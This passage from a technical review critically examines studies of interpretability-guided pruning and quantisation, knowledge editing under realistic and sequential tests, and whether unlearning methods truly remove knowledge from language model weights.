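The circuit analogy explains little of the advantage. Xiao and colleagues repeated the 2-bit MMLU test with simpler scores for choosing the weights. Weight size alone gave 33.0%, and gradient size alone gave 42.7%. Weight times gradient, a standard pruning criterion with the same form as Michel and colleagues' 2019 score for attention heads, gave 47.9%. The full formula, which adds a factor comparing the clean model with the corrupted one, gave 49.2%, an improvement of 1.3 points.

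Their reason for including |W| in the formula also seems wrong. They argue that it stops the method from neglecting important weights that happen to lie on a rounding level. But such a weight has W_q − W = 0, so its score is zero whatever the other factors are.

At 2 bits, the method mainly preserves accuracy on the task its sample data covers. Accuracy on MMLU's humanities questions was 48.0% when the sample data came from the humanities, 37.6% when it came from science and technology, and 31.2% when it came from Wikipedia. The original model scored 63.4%, and guessing would score 25%. At 3 bits, the choice of sample data mattered much less, with scores from 56.5% to 60.2%.

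### Choosing components to delete with circuits

Deleting a model's components damages it more than rounding their weights. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and using circuits, reports a direct comparison of pruning criteria, using each to remove 30% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by deleting whole attention heads and MLP neurons. The task was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The accuracies below are calculated from the reported shares of the original accuracy. Perplexity on Wikipedia text indicates how much general ability remains.

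| Criterion | Type | BoolQ accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model | – | 75.5% | 11 |
| Taylor | Standard | 77.5% | 94 |
| IBCircuit | Circuit | 74.4% | 156 |
| EAP-GP | Circuit | 70.0% | 56 |
| EAP | Circuit | 65.4% | 90 |
| EAP-IG | Circuit | 43.1% | 36 |
| Random | Control | 39.2% | 340,000 |
| CD-T | Circuit | 37.9% | 1,407 |
| Magnitude | Standard | 37.8% | 3,335 |
| Wanda | Standard | 37.8% | 13,000 |

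Taylor pruning, which uses the gradient of the loss to estimate the effect of a deletion, beat every circuit method on BoolQ. IBCircuit, which learns which components to keep, came close. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so always answering "yes" would score about 62% and always answering "no" about 38%. EAP therefore barely beat a constant answer, and the lowest-scoring models' answers probably no longer depended on the questions. Wanda's failure is weak evidence about its normal use, because it was designed to delete scattered weights.

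None of these models kept its general ability. The lowest perplexity was more than three times the original model's, and the two models that did best on BoolQ had perplexities of 94 and 156. Choosing a criterion by its score on one task would therefore produce a model that is much worse at predicting ordinary text.

*CircuitKIT* also compares these results with circuit faithfulness, which it measures by swapping activations, as localisation benchmarks do. Across ten criteria, those with more faithful circuits tended to retain less accuracy after pruning, with a rank correlation of −0.78. The comparison covers only one model, one task and one random seed, so the correlation may not be negative elsewhere. But it agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding, for factual knowledge, that the effect of swapping activations does not predict the effect of changing weights.

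In a similar test of mixed-precision quantisation, protecting the components with the highest circuit scores was not significantly worse than treating all components alike. That is a modest result for a method that requires finding a circuit first. Faithfulness measured by setting activations to zero did correlate with how much accuracy each criterion kept (0.73 over nine criteria). Rounding errors may resemble zeroed activations more than swapped ones.

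### Choosing layers to drop with a lens

Layer dropping is a cleaner case because the interpretability method changes one step of an existing rule. In *Output-Aware Block Influence*, Lemoi, Tripathy and colleagues (2026) point out that later layers can amplify a small change made by an earlier one. They used the Jacobian lens, a matrix J for each layer that estimates how a small change there affects the final residual stream on average. They multiplied the stream before and after a layer by J, then computed the cosine between the two results as usual.

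Suppose the stream is (10, 0) and a layer turns it into (10, 1). The cosine between the two is 0.995, so ShortGPT would treat the layer as nearly redundant. If later layers multiply the second coordinate by 10, the vectors become (10, 0) and (10, 10), and the cosine falls to 0.71.

The table shows average accuracy on up to 18 tasks, followed by perplexity, after removing eight layers.

| Model | Unpruned | ShortGPT's rule | With the lens |
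|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.1% / 13 | 38.2% / 202 | 44.7% / 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.7% / 9 | 30.9% / 4,204 | 37.9% / 36 |
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 60.0% / 33 | 31.3% / 1,580,000 | 50.6% / 73 |

The lens helped on all three models, and most on Gemma, where the ordinary rule deleted sensitive middle layers. Accuracy still fell substantially, by 9 to 18 points. Ranking layers only by the size of their estimated effect on the final stream gave lower accuracy than the ordinary rule, so the lens improved that rule but could not replace it.

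Lemoi and colleagues also removed one layer at a time and measured perplexity, which revealed Gemma's sensitive layers without any lens. Existing pruning methods choose layers this way, which takes one evaluation per layer. The main comparison does not include these methods, so it does not show whether the lens improves on this simple test or only approximates it with less computation.

### Damage that perplexity misses

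Interpretability might also help check a compressed model. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned GPT-2 and examined a known circuit of 26 attention heads that chooses which of two names completes a sentence. Removing 30% of the MLP neurons by magnitude left all 26 heads in place, but accuracy at choosing the name fell from 94.8% to 17.7%. The heads that copy a name to the output now attended to the wrong one. Removing 30% of the heads at random gave a higher accuracy of 36.4%, but a worse perplexity of 140, compared with 75 after the MLP pruning.

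This shows that, of two damaged models, the one with lower perplexity can still be worse at a particular skill. But one can find the failure by testing the model on the names, without knowing the circuit. Both perplexities are also far above the original 11.5, so no engineer would have accepted either model. Faumi and Sumanathilaka's explanation is doubtful too, because they attribute the failure to the loss of the largest neurons, although their procedure removes the smallest.

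A more practical concern for teams that already use SAEs is whether their features still work after pruning. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that Wanda preserves up to 3.7 times as many features as magnitude pruning at the same sparsity. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) ranks the two methods the same way and attributes the difference to how much each distorts the activations. But *How Pruning Reshapes Features* also finds that features that seemed to disappear had as much effect on the output as those that survived. Counting surviving features is therefore a poor way to judge whether a pruned model has kept its abilities.

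### Replacing activations with their explanation

A stricter test is to run the network on an SAE's reconstructions, which is close to Casper's demand for replacing part of a model with an explanation of it. The researcher passes an activation through the SAE and gives the later layers only the resulting sum of features. This discards whatever the SAE missed, and the rise in the model's loss measures how much that mattered.

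In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the activations at a single layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The features therefore captured much of the information in the activations, but losing the rest harmed prediction about as much as cutting training compute by 90%.

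In 2025, researchers at Anthropic replaced every MLP layer of an 18-layer model at once with cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that are trained to imitate the MLP layers instead of reconstructing activations. The resulting model chose the same next token as the original about half of the time on varied text. When analysing particular prompts, the researchers therefore added back the difference between the transcoders' outputs and those of the original layers, which makes the model's output exact but leaves part of the computation unexplained.

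Reconstruction error can look more favourable than the results of these tests. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* reports that existing SAEs for Gemma models leave less than 2.5% of the variance unexplained, even after Wanda has removed half the weights. But suppose one coordinate of an activation has variance 99 and another has variance 1. An SAE that ignores only the second leaves just 1% of the variance unexplained, yet it loses everything that later layers use from that coordinate.

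This kind of replacement does not make a model smaller either. A standard transformer layer working on vectors of length d has about 12d² weights. An SAE with 16 features per coordinate has 32d² weights in its two matrices, nearly three times as many, and the layers that produce its input still have to run.

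## Edited facts under realistic questions and thousands of edits

Researchers usually give an edit three scores. The success score is the share of edited questions that the model answers with the new fact, the paraphrase score is that share for reworded questions, and the third score measures whether the model preserves facts that should not change. For example, if an edit changes the Space Needle's location to Paris, the model passes if it completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Paris", gives the same answer to "Where can you visit the Space Needle?", and still places Seattle's Smith Tower in Seattle.

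None of these questions covers the consequences of the move. For example, the edited model should now say that visitors to the Space Needle pay in euros, but its answers about the tower's height and architects should stay the same. A model can pass all three tests and still say that the entrance fee is in dollars.

### Tests of implications

RippleEdits, a benchmark by Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023), checks roughly 5,000 edits for such consequences. Some of its questions combine the new fact with another fact, some use a different name for the subject, and some cover facts that the edit should not change. Methods that edit weights often failed to change related answers consistently. A simple baseline that put the new fact in the prompt scored best.

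MQuAKE, by Zexuan Zhong and colleagues (2023), tests edited models on questions that depend on a chain of facts. After an edit that changes the British prime minister, for example, a question might be "Who is married to the British prime minister?" The edited models could usually recall each new fact but failed on most of these questions. Zhong and colleagues got better results by storing the edits as text outside the model, splitting each question into steps and looking up the relevant edit at each step.

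The order of the layers is one likely cause. Suppose an edit changes which river flows through Paris, and the model is then asked which river flows through the city with the Eiffel Tower. "Paris" does not appear in the question, so the model may not retrieve it until after the early layers where editors usually make their changes, in which case the edited weights never receive the key for Paris.

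More recent editors have the same weakness. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEdit to edit a sequence of facts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The facts came from ZsRE, a standard set of short factual questions. The edited model gave the new answer to 69.5% of the edited questions and 55.5% of their paraphrases, but correctly answered only 8.6% of the questions about implications of the new facts.

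### Supplying part of the answer

Many earlier evaluations also overstated the success of the edit itself. They used teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer while the model predicts the next one. Suppose the new answer to "Who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene?" is "John Russell Hind", with one token per word, and the model would have answered "Aubert" on its own. It gets the first token wrong, but after the evaluator supplies "John", it may correctly predict "Russell" and "Hind" and score 67%. Teacher forcing also reveals how long the answer should be.

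In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Wanli Yang and colleagues tested single edits on questions from ordinary question-answering datasets and let the models answer freely. Average success was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports, and teacher forcing in the earlier tests was the main cause of the gap. The methods failed badly after only 1,000 successive edits.

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the scoring methods on the same edited models in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*. They edited 1,000 ZsRE facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct with AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit. RLEdit uses a second network, trained by reinforcement learning, to produce the weight changes, while UltraEdit calculates them directly from gradients. The table gives percentages, and its last column comes from a multiple-choice test.

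| Editor | Answer supplied | Free answer, exact match | Free answer, judged by a model | Picks the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 37.3 |

Supplying the answer during evaluation (teacher forcing) more than doubled the unedited model's score. It also understated differences between editors, since UltraEdit was 6 points behind AlphaEdit with teacher forcing and 20 points behind without it.

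### Repeating a fact without choosing it

In the multiple-choice test, the model is asked to choose from its own memory between its original answer and the new one, sometimes with "uncertain" as a third option. Gu and colleagues call it surface compliance when a model writes the new answer freely but does not choose it on this test. Models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit did barely better on the test than the unedited model. In another comparison, they chose the new answer less often than the unedited model and chose "uncertain" much more often.

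Gu and colleagues conclude that such edits make the model imitate the target answer without replacing its internal belief. The test supports only the narrower claim that the edit does not carry over to a format where the old answer is also visible. Listing the old answer may make the model more likely to give it, and the new wording may also change the activations enough to weaken the edit. Either way, the failure matters in practice because users often mention outdated information in their questions.

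The researchers also added passages to the prompt. Without a passage, the model edited by AlphaEdit chose the new answer 79.4% of the time, the best result among these edits. A passage supporting the old answer reduced this to 5.9%, below the unedited model's 14.0%. With a passage supporting the new answer, the unedited model chose it 88.5% of the time, so a suitable passage worked better than the best edit.

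Facts can change more than once, so Gu and colleagues then replaced each new answer with a false one and finally edited the first new answer back in. AlphaEdit scored 79.4% on the multiple-choice test after the first round and 56.8% after the third, although the target answers were the same. RLEdit fell from 41.9% to 27.8%. The researchers attribute this to permanent traces of the conflicting edits. But the third round also came after 2,000 other edits, and that many edits to unrelated facts might have caused the same damage. Testing this would require a control with 2,000 unrelated edits.

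### How errors accumulate in a sequence

Batch editing calculates one change to the weights that fits all the facts jointly. In sequential editing, each edit starts from weights that earlier edits have already changed. If C is the identity in the two-dimensional ROME example, a second edit with key (0.8, 0.6) moves the output for the first edit's key, (1, 0), by 80% of the second edit's gap. ROME protects a fixed sample of keys, which does not include the keys of earlier edits.

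Real keys usually overlap less, but small disturbances add up. Suppose each later edit moves an earlier fact's output by 1% of the gap that the earlier edit closed. If all these shifts point in the same direction, 100 edits move the output by the whole gap. If the directions are unrelated, the total shift grows with the square root of the number of edits, so it takes about 10,000.

Ren and colleagues compared single edits with sequences of edits. The models answered freely, and another language model judged whether each answer had the right meaning. The table shows percentages for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. GRACE stores replacement activations outside the weights, and SCR retrieves relevant facts and adds them to the prompt.

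| Method | One edit: success / implications / unrelated facts | Sequence: success / implications / unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 / 4.4 / 15.5 | 3.0 / 4.4 / 15.5 |
| ROME | 36.0 / 18.0 / 3.0 | 1.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0 / 8.9 / 13.5 | 46.0 / 7.6 / 8.0 |
| GRACE | 31.0 / 4.0 / 15.5 | 38.0 / 4.0 / 15.5 |
| SCR | 85.0 / 41.9 / 15.5 | 90.0 / 45.3 / 15.5 |

A sequence of ROME edits destroyed the model, whereas AlphaEdit maintained its success rate. Accuracy in mathematics fell almost to zero after 100 ROME edits but hardly changed after 100 AlphaEdit edits. Even a single edit worked less than half the time with either method. In some cases, the edited model produced the right next token but then returned to the old fact in its written reasoning.

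Ren and colleagues also offer a theory of why editing weights causes widespread damage. They split a layer's activations into perpendicular directions and divide the change an edit causes along each direction by the typical size of the activations there. If that size is 1 in one direction and 0.001 in another, a change of 0.01 is 1% of the typical size in the first and ten times the typical size in the second. In most of the layers measured in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the activations vary tens of millions of times more along the strongest direction than along the weakest. If successive edits push the activations the same way along a weak direction, the distortion grows in proportion to the number of edits.

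This theorem follows almost directly from the definition, since dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio. It does not show that later layers use the weak directions, and the researchers call the theory a hypothesis. Their evidence is a correlation between this distortion and performance over successive steps. The correlation was −0.86 for ROME's success rate, but damage and distortion both grow with the number of edits, so they would probably correlate even if neither caused the other. For AlphaEdit, the correlation was −0.20 and not statistically significant. The results therefore show that many current editors cause damage, but not that every method of editing weights must do so.

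### Half a million edits

WikiBigEdit, by Lukas Thede and colleagues (2025), contains more than 500,000 questions based on real changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. Thede and colleagues compared editing with two alternatives, retrieving facts when a question is asked and continued fine-tuning with LoRA. Retrieval gave the most accurate answers but required more computation for each question. Fine-tuning also did better than the specialised editors, several of which broke down early in the sequence of edits.

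Later editors withstood many more edits on the same data. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that RLEdit, UltraEdit and some related editors share a step it calls lifelong normalisation. For each edit, these methods compute a gradient v, which describes how to move a layer's output towards the new answer. They replace each coordinate of v with (v − m)/s, where m and s are that coordinate's running mean and standard deviation over all the gradients so far. They then calculate a weight change, with a penalty on its size.

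Subtracting the mean matters because anything the gradients have in common accumulates. Suppose each gradient is the sum of a shared vector of length 1 and an unrelated vector of length 1. After 10,000 edits, the shared parts add up to a vector of length 10,000, but the unrelated parts add up to one of only about 100. The estimate of the mean also improves with more edits, which may explain why later edits, surprisingly, worked better after the earlier ones than when the researchers started in the middle of the sequence.

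Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, each weight change has a bounded size and changes for unrelated edits become nearly perpendicular on average. One condition is that the distribution of gradients shifts less and less over time. They argue that normalisation helps meet this condition, but bounding each weight change does not make the changes shrink, so the condition remains an assumption. They support it by showing that the running estimates stabilise, but a running mean moves less with each new batch even when the gradients keep shifting.

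In their main ablation, their own editor, StableEdit, had a success score of 78.9% after 20,000 edits to Mistral-7B. Without normalisation, the score was 39.13%, almost the same as the unedited model's 39.14%, and the scores for paraphrases and unrelated facts were also close to the unedited model's. The edits without normalisation seem to have been too weak to have any effect, so this result does not show that normalisation prevents damage. A fairer test would also adjust the step size for the version without normalisation.

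StableEdit's success score was still 72.4% after 500,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, made in batches of 100. Its score for unrelated facts rose from 38.9% to 53.8%, so this score must measure something besides preservation. The many similar questions may have taught the model what kind of answer to give. The scores may also depend on teacher forcing, which UltraEdit's designers used and which Ma and colleagues may have kept because they were following earlier practice. Questions that combine several facts remained difficult. After 20,000 edits to Mistral, StableEdit scored 37.2% on them, compared with 29.9% for the version without normalisation, which left the model practically unedited.

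### Making a sequence match a batch

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) compared applying edits one at a time with applying them all at once on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using CounterFact, a set of false statements for editors to insert. All three researchers behind BetaEdit also worked on this paper. When the team applied edits one at a time, MEMIT and AlphaEdit broke down within about 2,000 edits, and the model also became much worse at classifying the sentiment of sentences. When they applied all the edits as one batch, the model still worked after 10,000.

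Their remedy uses the fact that MEMIT's batch formula depends on the edits only through two sums. With k for an edit's key and r for its gap, these are

A = C₀ + Σ kkᵀ and B = Σ rkᵀ,

and the weight change is Δ = BA⁻¹. When a new edit arrives, the editor adds its key and gap to the sums and solves again from the original weights. The matrices stay the same size however many edits there are. An equivalent rule updates the previous change directly:

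Δ_new = Δ + (r − Δk)kᵀA⁻¹.

The term r − Δk is the part of the new edit's gap that earlier edits have not closed. If every key and gap stays fixed, either rule gives exactly the batch solution after every edit. This follows from straightforward algebra, however the keys overlap. The sequence therefore has any weakness that the batch edit has.

The guarantee holds only if the editor keeps the original weights and measures keys and gaps on them. It covers a single layer, or several layers with independent targets. MEMIT normally edits layers in order, so changing one layer alters the keys that reach the next. In this setting, applying the remedy to Qwen3-8B gave a success score of 89.7% after 10,000 CounterFact edits, compared with 92.1% for batch editing. Recalculating the targets on the updated model raised the score to 93.8%, which is better than the batch result, but the method is then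 no longer equivalent to batch editing.

Rounding errors also matter. With independent layers, the batch version and the version that solves again from the original weights both scored 91.3% after 10,000 edits. A faster version that updates A⁻¹ directly scored 81.2%. Liu and colleagues report that their method made 10,000 edits in 9 hours, compared with 16 for MEMIT, but they timed the faster, less accurate version.

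Their second theorem tries to explain why other sequential methods fail by giving upper bounds on the size of the edited weights. With the number of edits, the bound grows linearly if the method ignores earlier edits, grows logarithmically if it protects earlier keys, and stays constant for the remedy. In a one-dimensional example, every key is 1, C₀ is 1 and every edit has the same gap r. After 100 edits, the total change is 50r for the first method, 4.2r for the second and 0.99r for the remedy.

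However, the example keeps adding the full gap after earlier edits have closed most of it. AlphaEdit, which protects earlier keys, uses a formula that measures the gap on the current weights. Measuring it this way in the example also gives 0.99r if the target stays fixed. The logarithmic growth therefore requires targets that keep moving away, and the theorem does not show that real targets do so.

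The constant bound also assumes that the edit keys span every dimension of the layer's input. In Llama-3-8B, that input has 14,336 dimensions, which 10,000 keys cannot span, so the assumption is false throughout the experiment. A similar argument that uses only C₀, which has full rank, gives a bound that grows with the square root of the number of edits. The measured weights in Qwen3-8B kept growing, though more and more slowly. The size of the first edited layer rose from 170 after 1,000 edits to 212 after 10,000.

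The experimental results are stronger than this theory. As the number of CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B rose from 1,000 to 10,000, the success score fell only from 98.8% to 91.3%, and accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. But after 10,000 edits the model gave the new answer for only 49.0% of paraphrases, and these scores do not cover the implications of the edited facts. Liu and colleagues themselves list superficial editing as an unsolved problem.

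Results for a "sequence" of edits also depend on how many are applied at once. Ma and colleagues used AlphaEdit to apply 20,000 ZsRE edits, 100 at a time, and the success score was still 86.1% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but zero on Mistral-7B.

### Editing or looking the fact up

The simplest alternative to editing is to store new facts as text and put the relevant ones in the prompt. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) builds on this idea with LightEdit, which retrieves candidate facts and uses a small classifier to remove those irrelevant to the question. If any facts remain, LightEdit adds them to the prompt and lowers the probability of the first token of the old answer. Otherwise, the model answers as usual.

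On data from RippleEdits, LightEdit and AlphaEdit both gave the new answer to more than 98% of the edited questions. But LightEdit scored 96.3% on generality, compared with 48.2% for AlphaEdit, and left 99.8% of unrelated answers unchanged, compared with 28.6%. Not all retrieval methods do as well as LightEdit. RECIPE, which also uses retrieval, averaged 93.8% on ZsRE but 54.7% on the RippleEdits data. Jung and colleagues attribute the drop to RECIPE having been trained for a particular dataset.

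Liu and colleagues provide good evidence that weight editing can beat some external methods, which leave the weights unchanged, on paraphrased questions, but they did not test SCR or LightEdit. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their version of AlphaEdit gave the new answer to 92.5% of edited questions and 71.4% of paraphrases. IKE, which puts example edits in the prompt, scored 100% and 51.2%, and GRACE scored 100% and 13.8%. On unrelated facts, their editor scored 20.8%, close to the external methods' 21.6%.

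Edited models also answer faster. In the same test, a query took 0.32 seconds with the edited model and 1.28 seconds with IKE, because IKE adds text to the prompt, which takes longer to process. Ren and colleagues found that storing a new fact as text was faster than changing the weights, but retrieval slowed down every later question. Editing is therefore most attractive for a fact that people ask about often and that seldom changes, since each change requires another edit to the weights, rather than replacing one sentence in an external memory.

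## Whether erased knowledge can be recovered

Erasure should leave no answer to find, whereas an edit replaces one answer with another. The standard for success depends on the purpose. If a hiring tool must ignore gender, it is enough to hide gender from the classifier that reads the model's activations. A company that runs a chatbot for children may only need to stop it from talking about guns. A developer who publishes a model's weights must remove dangerous knowledge from the weights themselves, because anyone can retrain a published model.

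Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose that it had dated from 1949 and that the model had learned this instead. If unlearning fully removes the fact, the weights afterwards give no clue as to which year the model originally learned. Formally, let Y be the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. Removal then means that

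I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The definition suits only facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge. A model that always answers "I don't know" can still fail to meet it, because its weights may contain the date.

### Hiding a concept from a classifier

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a linear classifier to detect a concept in a model's activations, then removes the direction the classifier uses from every activation. It repeats both steps on the modified activations until a newly trained classifier does no better than chance.

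INLP can remove much more than the concept. In the earlier example, the activation is (z + n, n), where z marks the concept and n is noise. A classifier along (1, −1) recovers z exactly. Projecting out that direction leaves both coordinates equal to z/2 + n, from which a new classifier can still predict z better than chance. INLP therefore removes (1, 1) as well, which leaves nothing. LEACE makes the smallest average change that provably prevents linear classifiers from predicting the concept, and it leaves (n, n).

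In their usual form, both methods change activations while the model runs and leave its weights unchanged. They suit an organisation that controls the running model, but anyone with a copy of the weights can skip the projection.

### Suppressing knowledge in language models

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), by Nathaniel Li and colleagues (2024), fine-tunes a few layers so that text on the unwanted topic produces meaningless activations. It minimises

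‖h(x) − cu‖² + α‖h(x′) − h₀(x′)‖²,

where x is text on the unwanted topic and x′ is other text. The activation after training is h, the original activation is h₀, u is a fixed random direction, c sets its size, and α sets how strongly to protect other topics. When the topic comes up, later layers receive noise. Nothing in this objective requires the weights that store the facts to change, since it is enough to corrupt the signal on its way through the network.

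Eoin Farrell, Yeu-Tong Lau and Arthur Conmy (2024) instead steered Gemma models with SAE features related to biology. Setting an active feature to zero did little, so they set it to a negative value. Changing a single feature suppressed some answers with few side effects, but changing many at once did at least as much unwanted damage as RMU. The method has to run at every step, so it does not protect a model whose weights are published.

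*CRISP* (2025) describes a way to build this suppression into the weights. The method selects SAE features that are more active on the unwanted text than on other text, then fine-tunes the model to keep them inactive on the unwanted text.

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) introduced PISCES, which edits the weights without fine-tuning. An MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of its value vectors, so an SAE trained on the outputs can also break each value vector down into features. To find the features for Harry Potter, the researchers converted each feature's direction into next-token scores and looked for features whose highest or lowest scores belonged to words from the books. If such a feature was strong in a value vector, they replaced its coefficient with −μm, where m is the feature's largest coefficient in any value vector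 of the layer and μ sets the strength of the edit. They then rebuilt the vector and put it back in the model. They left the other vectors alone because each reconstruction adds a small error.

If a feature held everything the model had stored about a concept, setting it to zero should be enough to remove that knowledge. The negative coefficients push the layer's output away from the concept, which may compensate for knowledge that the SAE missed or that other layers supply.

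### Private facts: features against neurons

Chen, Cao and colleagues (*The Knowledge Microscope*, 2025) compared SAE features with neurons as units for erasing private information. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on 1,500 invented facts, such as a person's social security number, with six wordings of each question. Then they set selected weights in the second MLP matrix to zero. The neuron method zeroed all the output weights of each neuron associated with the facts. Their own method, FeatureErase, used the SAE to find the weights in the matrix that contributed most to the relevant features, and zeroed those.

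After erasure with FeatureErase, the models failed on about 80% of the original questions and 70% of the reworded ones. With the neuron method, they failed on about 65% and 25%. The models edited with FeatureErase still answered about 70% of unrelated questions correctly, compared with 20% for the neuron method, and their perplexity changed about a third as much.

Features were clearly the better unit in this comparison, but the competing method was a weak baseline because it left only 20% of unrelated answers correct. The comparison does not show whether FeatureErase beats RMU or ordinary fine-tuning. None of its measures involves retraining the models, so it shows only that they stopped stating the facts, which may still be in the weights. How easily the facts come back also depends on how the models learned them.

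### The recovery test

Deeb and Roger's test starts with a set of facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unconnected events. A developer unlearns all of them. The tester then retrains the model on some of the facts and asks about the rest. The retraining cannot teach the held-out facts, so if the model can answer questions about them again, the unlearning had only hidden them. The result is a recovery rate,

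accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining,

with both accuracies measured on the held-out facts.

Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which makes the unwanted text less likely while keeping other text likely. They then retrained the model on 628 questions, with up to six passes, and tested it on 157 others. When unlearning had lowered accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%, the recovery rate for knowledge from the model's original training was at least 88% with every method. Most of the unwanted facts were still recoverable even after a stronger RMU setting that cut accuracy on other subjects to 25%.

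For invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning, RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the other two methods' rates were below 35%. Guessing among four options gives a rate of about 25% if the original model answers nearly every question correctly, so little of the knowledge had been recovered. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially, which makes them easier to remove. Tests on newly taught facts, like the one for FeatureErase, may therefore make erasure look more durable than it would be for older knowledge.

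In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) applied RMU and another method, LLMU, then restored nearly all the lost performance by training on data unrelated to the unwanted topic. Rewording a question or putting five example questions before it could also raise accuracy more than tenfold.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why erased knowledge can return, based on networks trained on logical clauses. In these networks, erasure often left the weights close to their original values, so a small change could undo it. Erased concepts could reappear after training on unrelated clauses, and the weights moved back along the direction in which erasure had shifted them.

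### Recovery after newer methods

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested PISCES on 11 concepts. To test recovery, they fine-tuned each edited model on Wikipedia text about the concept, after removing passages that contained answers to the test questions. Scores in the table are percentages of the original model's score, first for Gemma-2-2B and then for Llama-3.1-8B. ELM trains a LoRA to make a model behave as if it did not know the concept.

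| Method | Concept, after erasure | Concept, after retraining | Similar topics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16 / 25 | 52 / 101 | 38 / 59 | 57 / 93 |
| AlphaEdit | 25 / 74 | 80 / 102 | 40 / 77 | 57 / 81 |
| ELM | 15 / 21 | 85 / 103 | 54 / 71 | 89 / 98 |
| RMU | 22 / 8 | 79 / 93 | 77 / 87 | 92 / 99 |
| PISCES | 14 / 8 | 52 / 65 | 84 / 88 | 97 / 99 |

PISCES did the least damage to similar topics and general knowledge, and retraining restored less accuracy after PISCES than after RMU or ELM on both models. Retraining still restored more than half of the original accuracy. Some scores exceed 100% because they are relative to the original model before any retraining, whereas Deeb and Roger retrained the original model too.

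A badly damaged model may fail to recover erased knowledge simply because it has trouble answering any question, so recovery results need to be read alongside measures of damage. On Gemma, the model edited with MEMIT recovered no more than the one edited with PISCES, but it had also lost 43% of its MMLU score and half of its score for following instructions.

PISCES also depends on the SAE having a suitable feature. It worked best for concepts with clearly matching features, such as golf and baseball, and worse for uranium. This is a serious limitation for removing hazardous knowledge, because the topics that need to be removed may not be ones the SAE represents well.

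More recently, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, argued that erasure fails partly because it overlooks the token embeddings. Their method, EMBER, approximates these vectors as sums of features that each belong to a small set of tokens. If yᵢzᵢ is the contribution of feature i to an embedding e, EMBER replaces e with

e − δ Σ yᵢzᵢ,

where the sum covers the features for the unwanted concept. An engineer can combine this with RMU, CRISP or SNMF, which finds similar features in MLP activations and removes their directions from the MLP weights.

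They tested 18 concepts with four-option questions. They retrained the models with two passes through paragraphs about the concept that did not contain the answers. By then, knowledge erased with RMU or CRISP had stopped recovering on the smaller model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Concept, after erasure | Concept, after retraining | Similar topics | MMLU |
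|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | – | 92.4 | 65.0 |
| RMU | 22.8 | 70 | 78.0 | 62.2 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 76 | 76.6 | 59.3 |
| RMU + EMBER | 22.2 | 47 | 81.6 | 62.0 |
| CRISP + EMBER | 26.9 | 52 | 79.2 | 60.4 |
| SNMF + EMBER | 29.1 | 35 | 76.4 | 60.4 |

The retrained RMU model regained 76% of the original model's lead over the 25% expected from guessing, and the retrained CRISP model regained 86%. The model edited with both SNMF and EMBER regained only 17%, but this combination also lowered scores by 16 points on similar topics and nearly 5 on MMLU. On Gemma-2-2B, retraining raised the combination's score from about 38% to 44%, while RMU and CRISP ended at 56% and 55%.

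Suslik and colleagues left PISCES out of this comparison because it mainly suppresses answers to open questions. In a separate test on eight concepts, PISCES cut Llama's accuracy on open questions from 74.5% to 5.3%, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only from 86.2% to 51.5%. The model had mostly stopped producing answers that it could still pick from a list.

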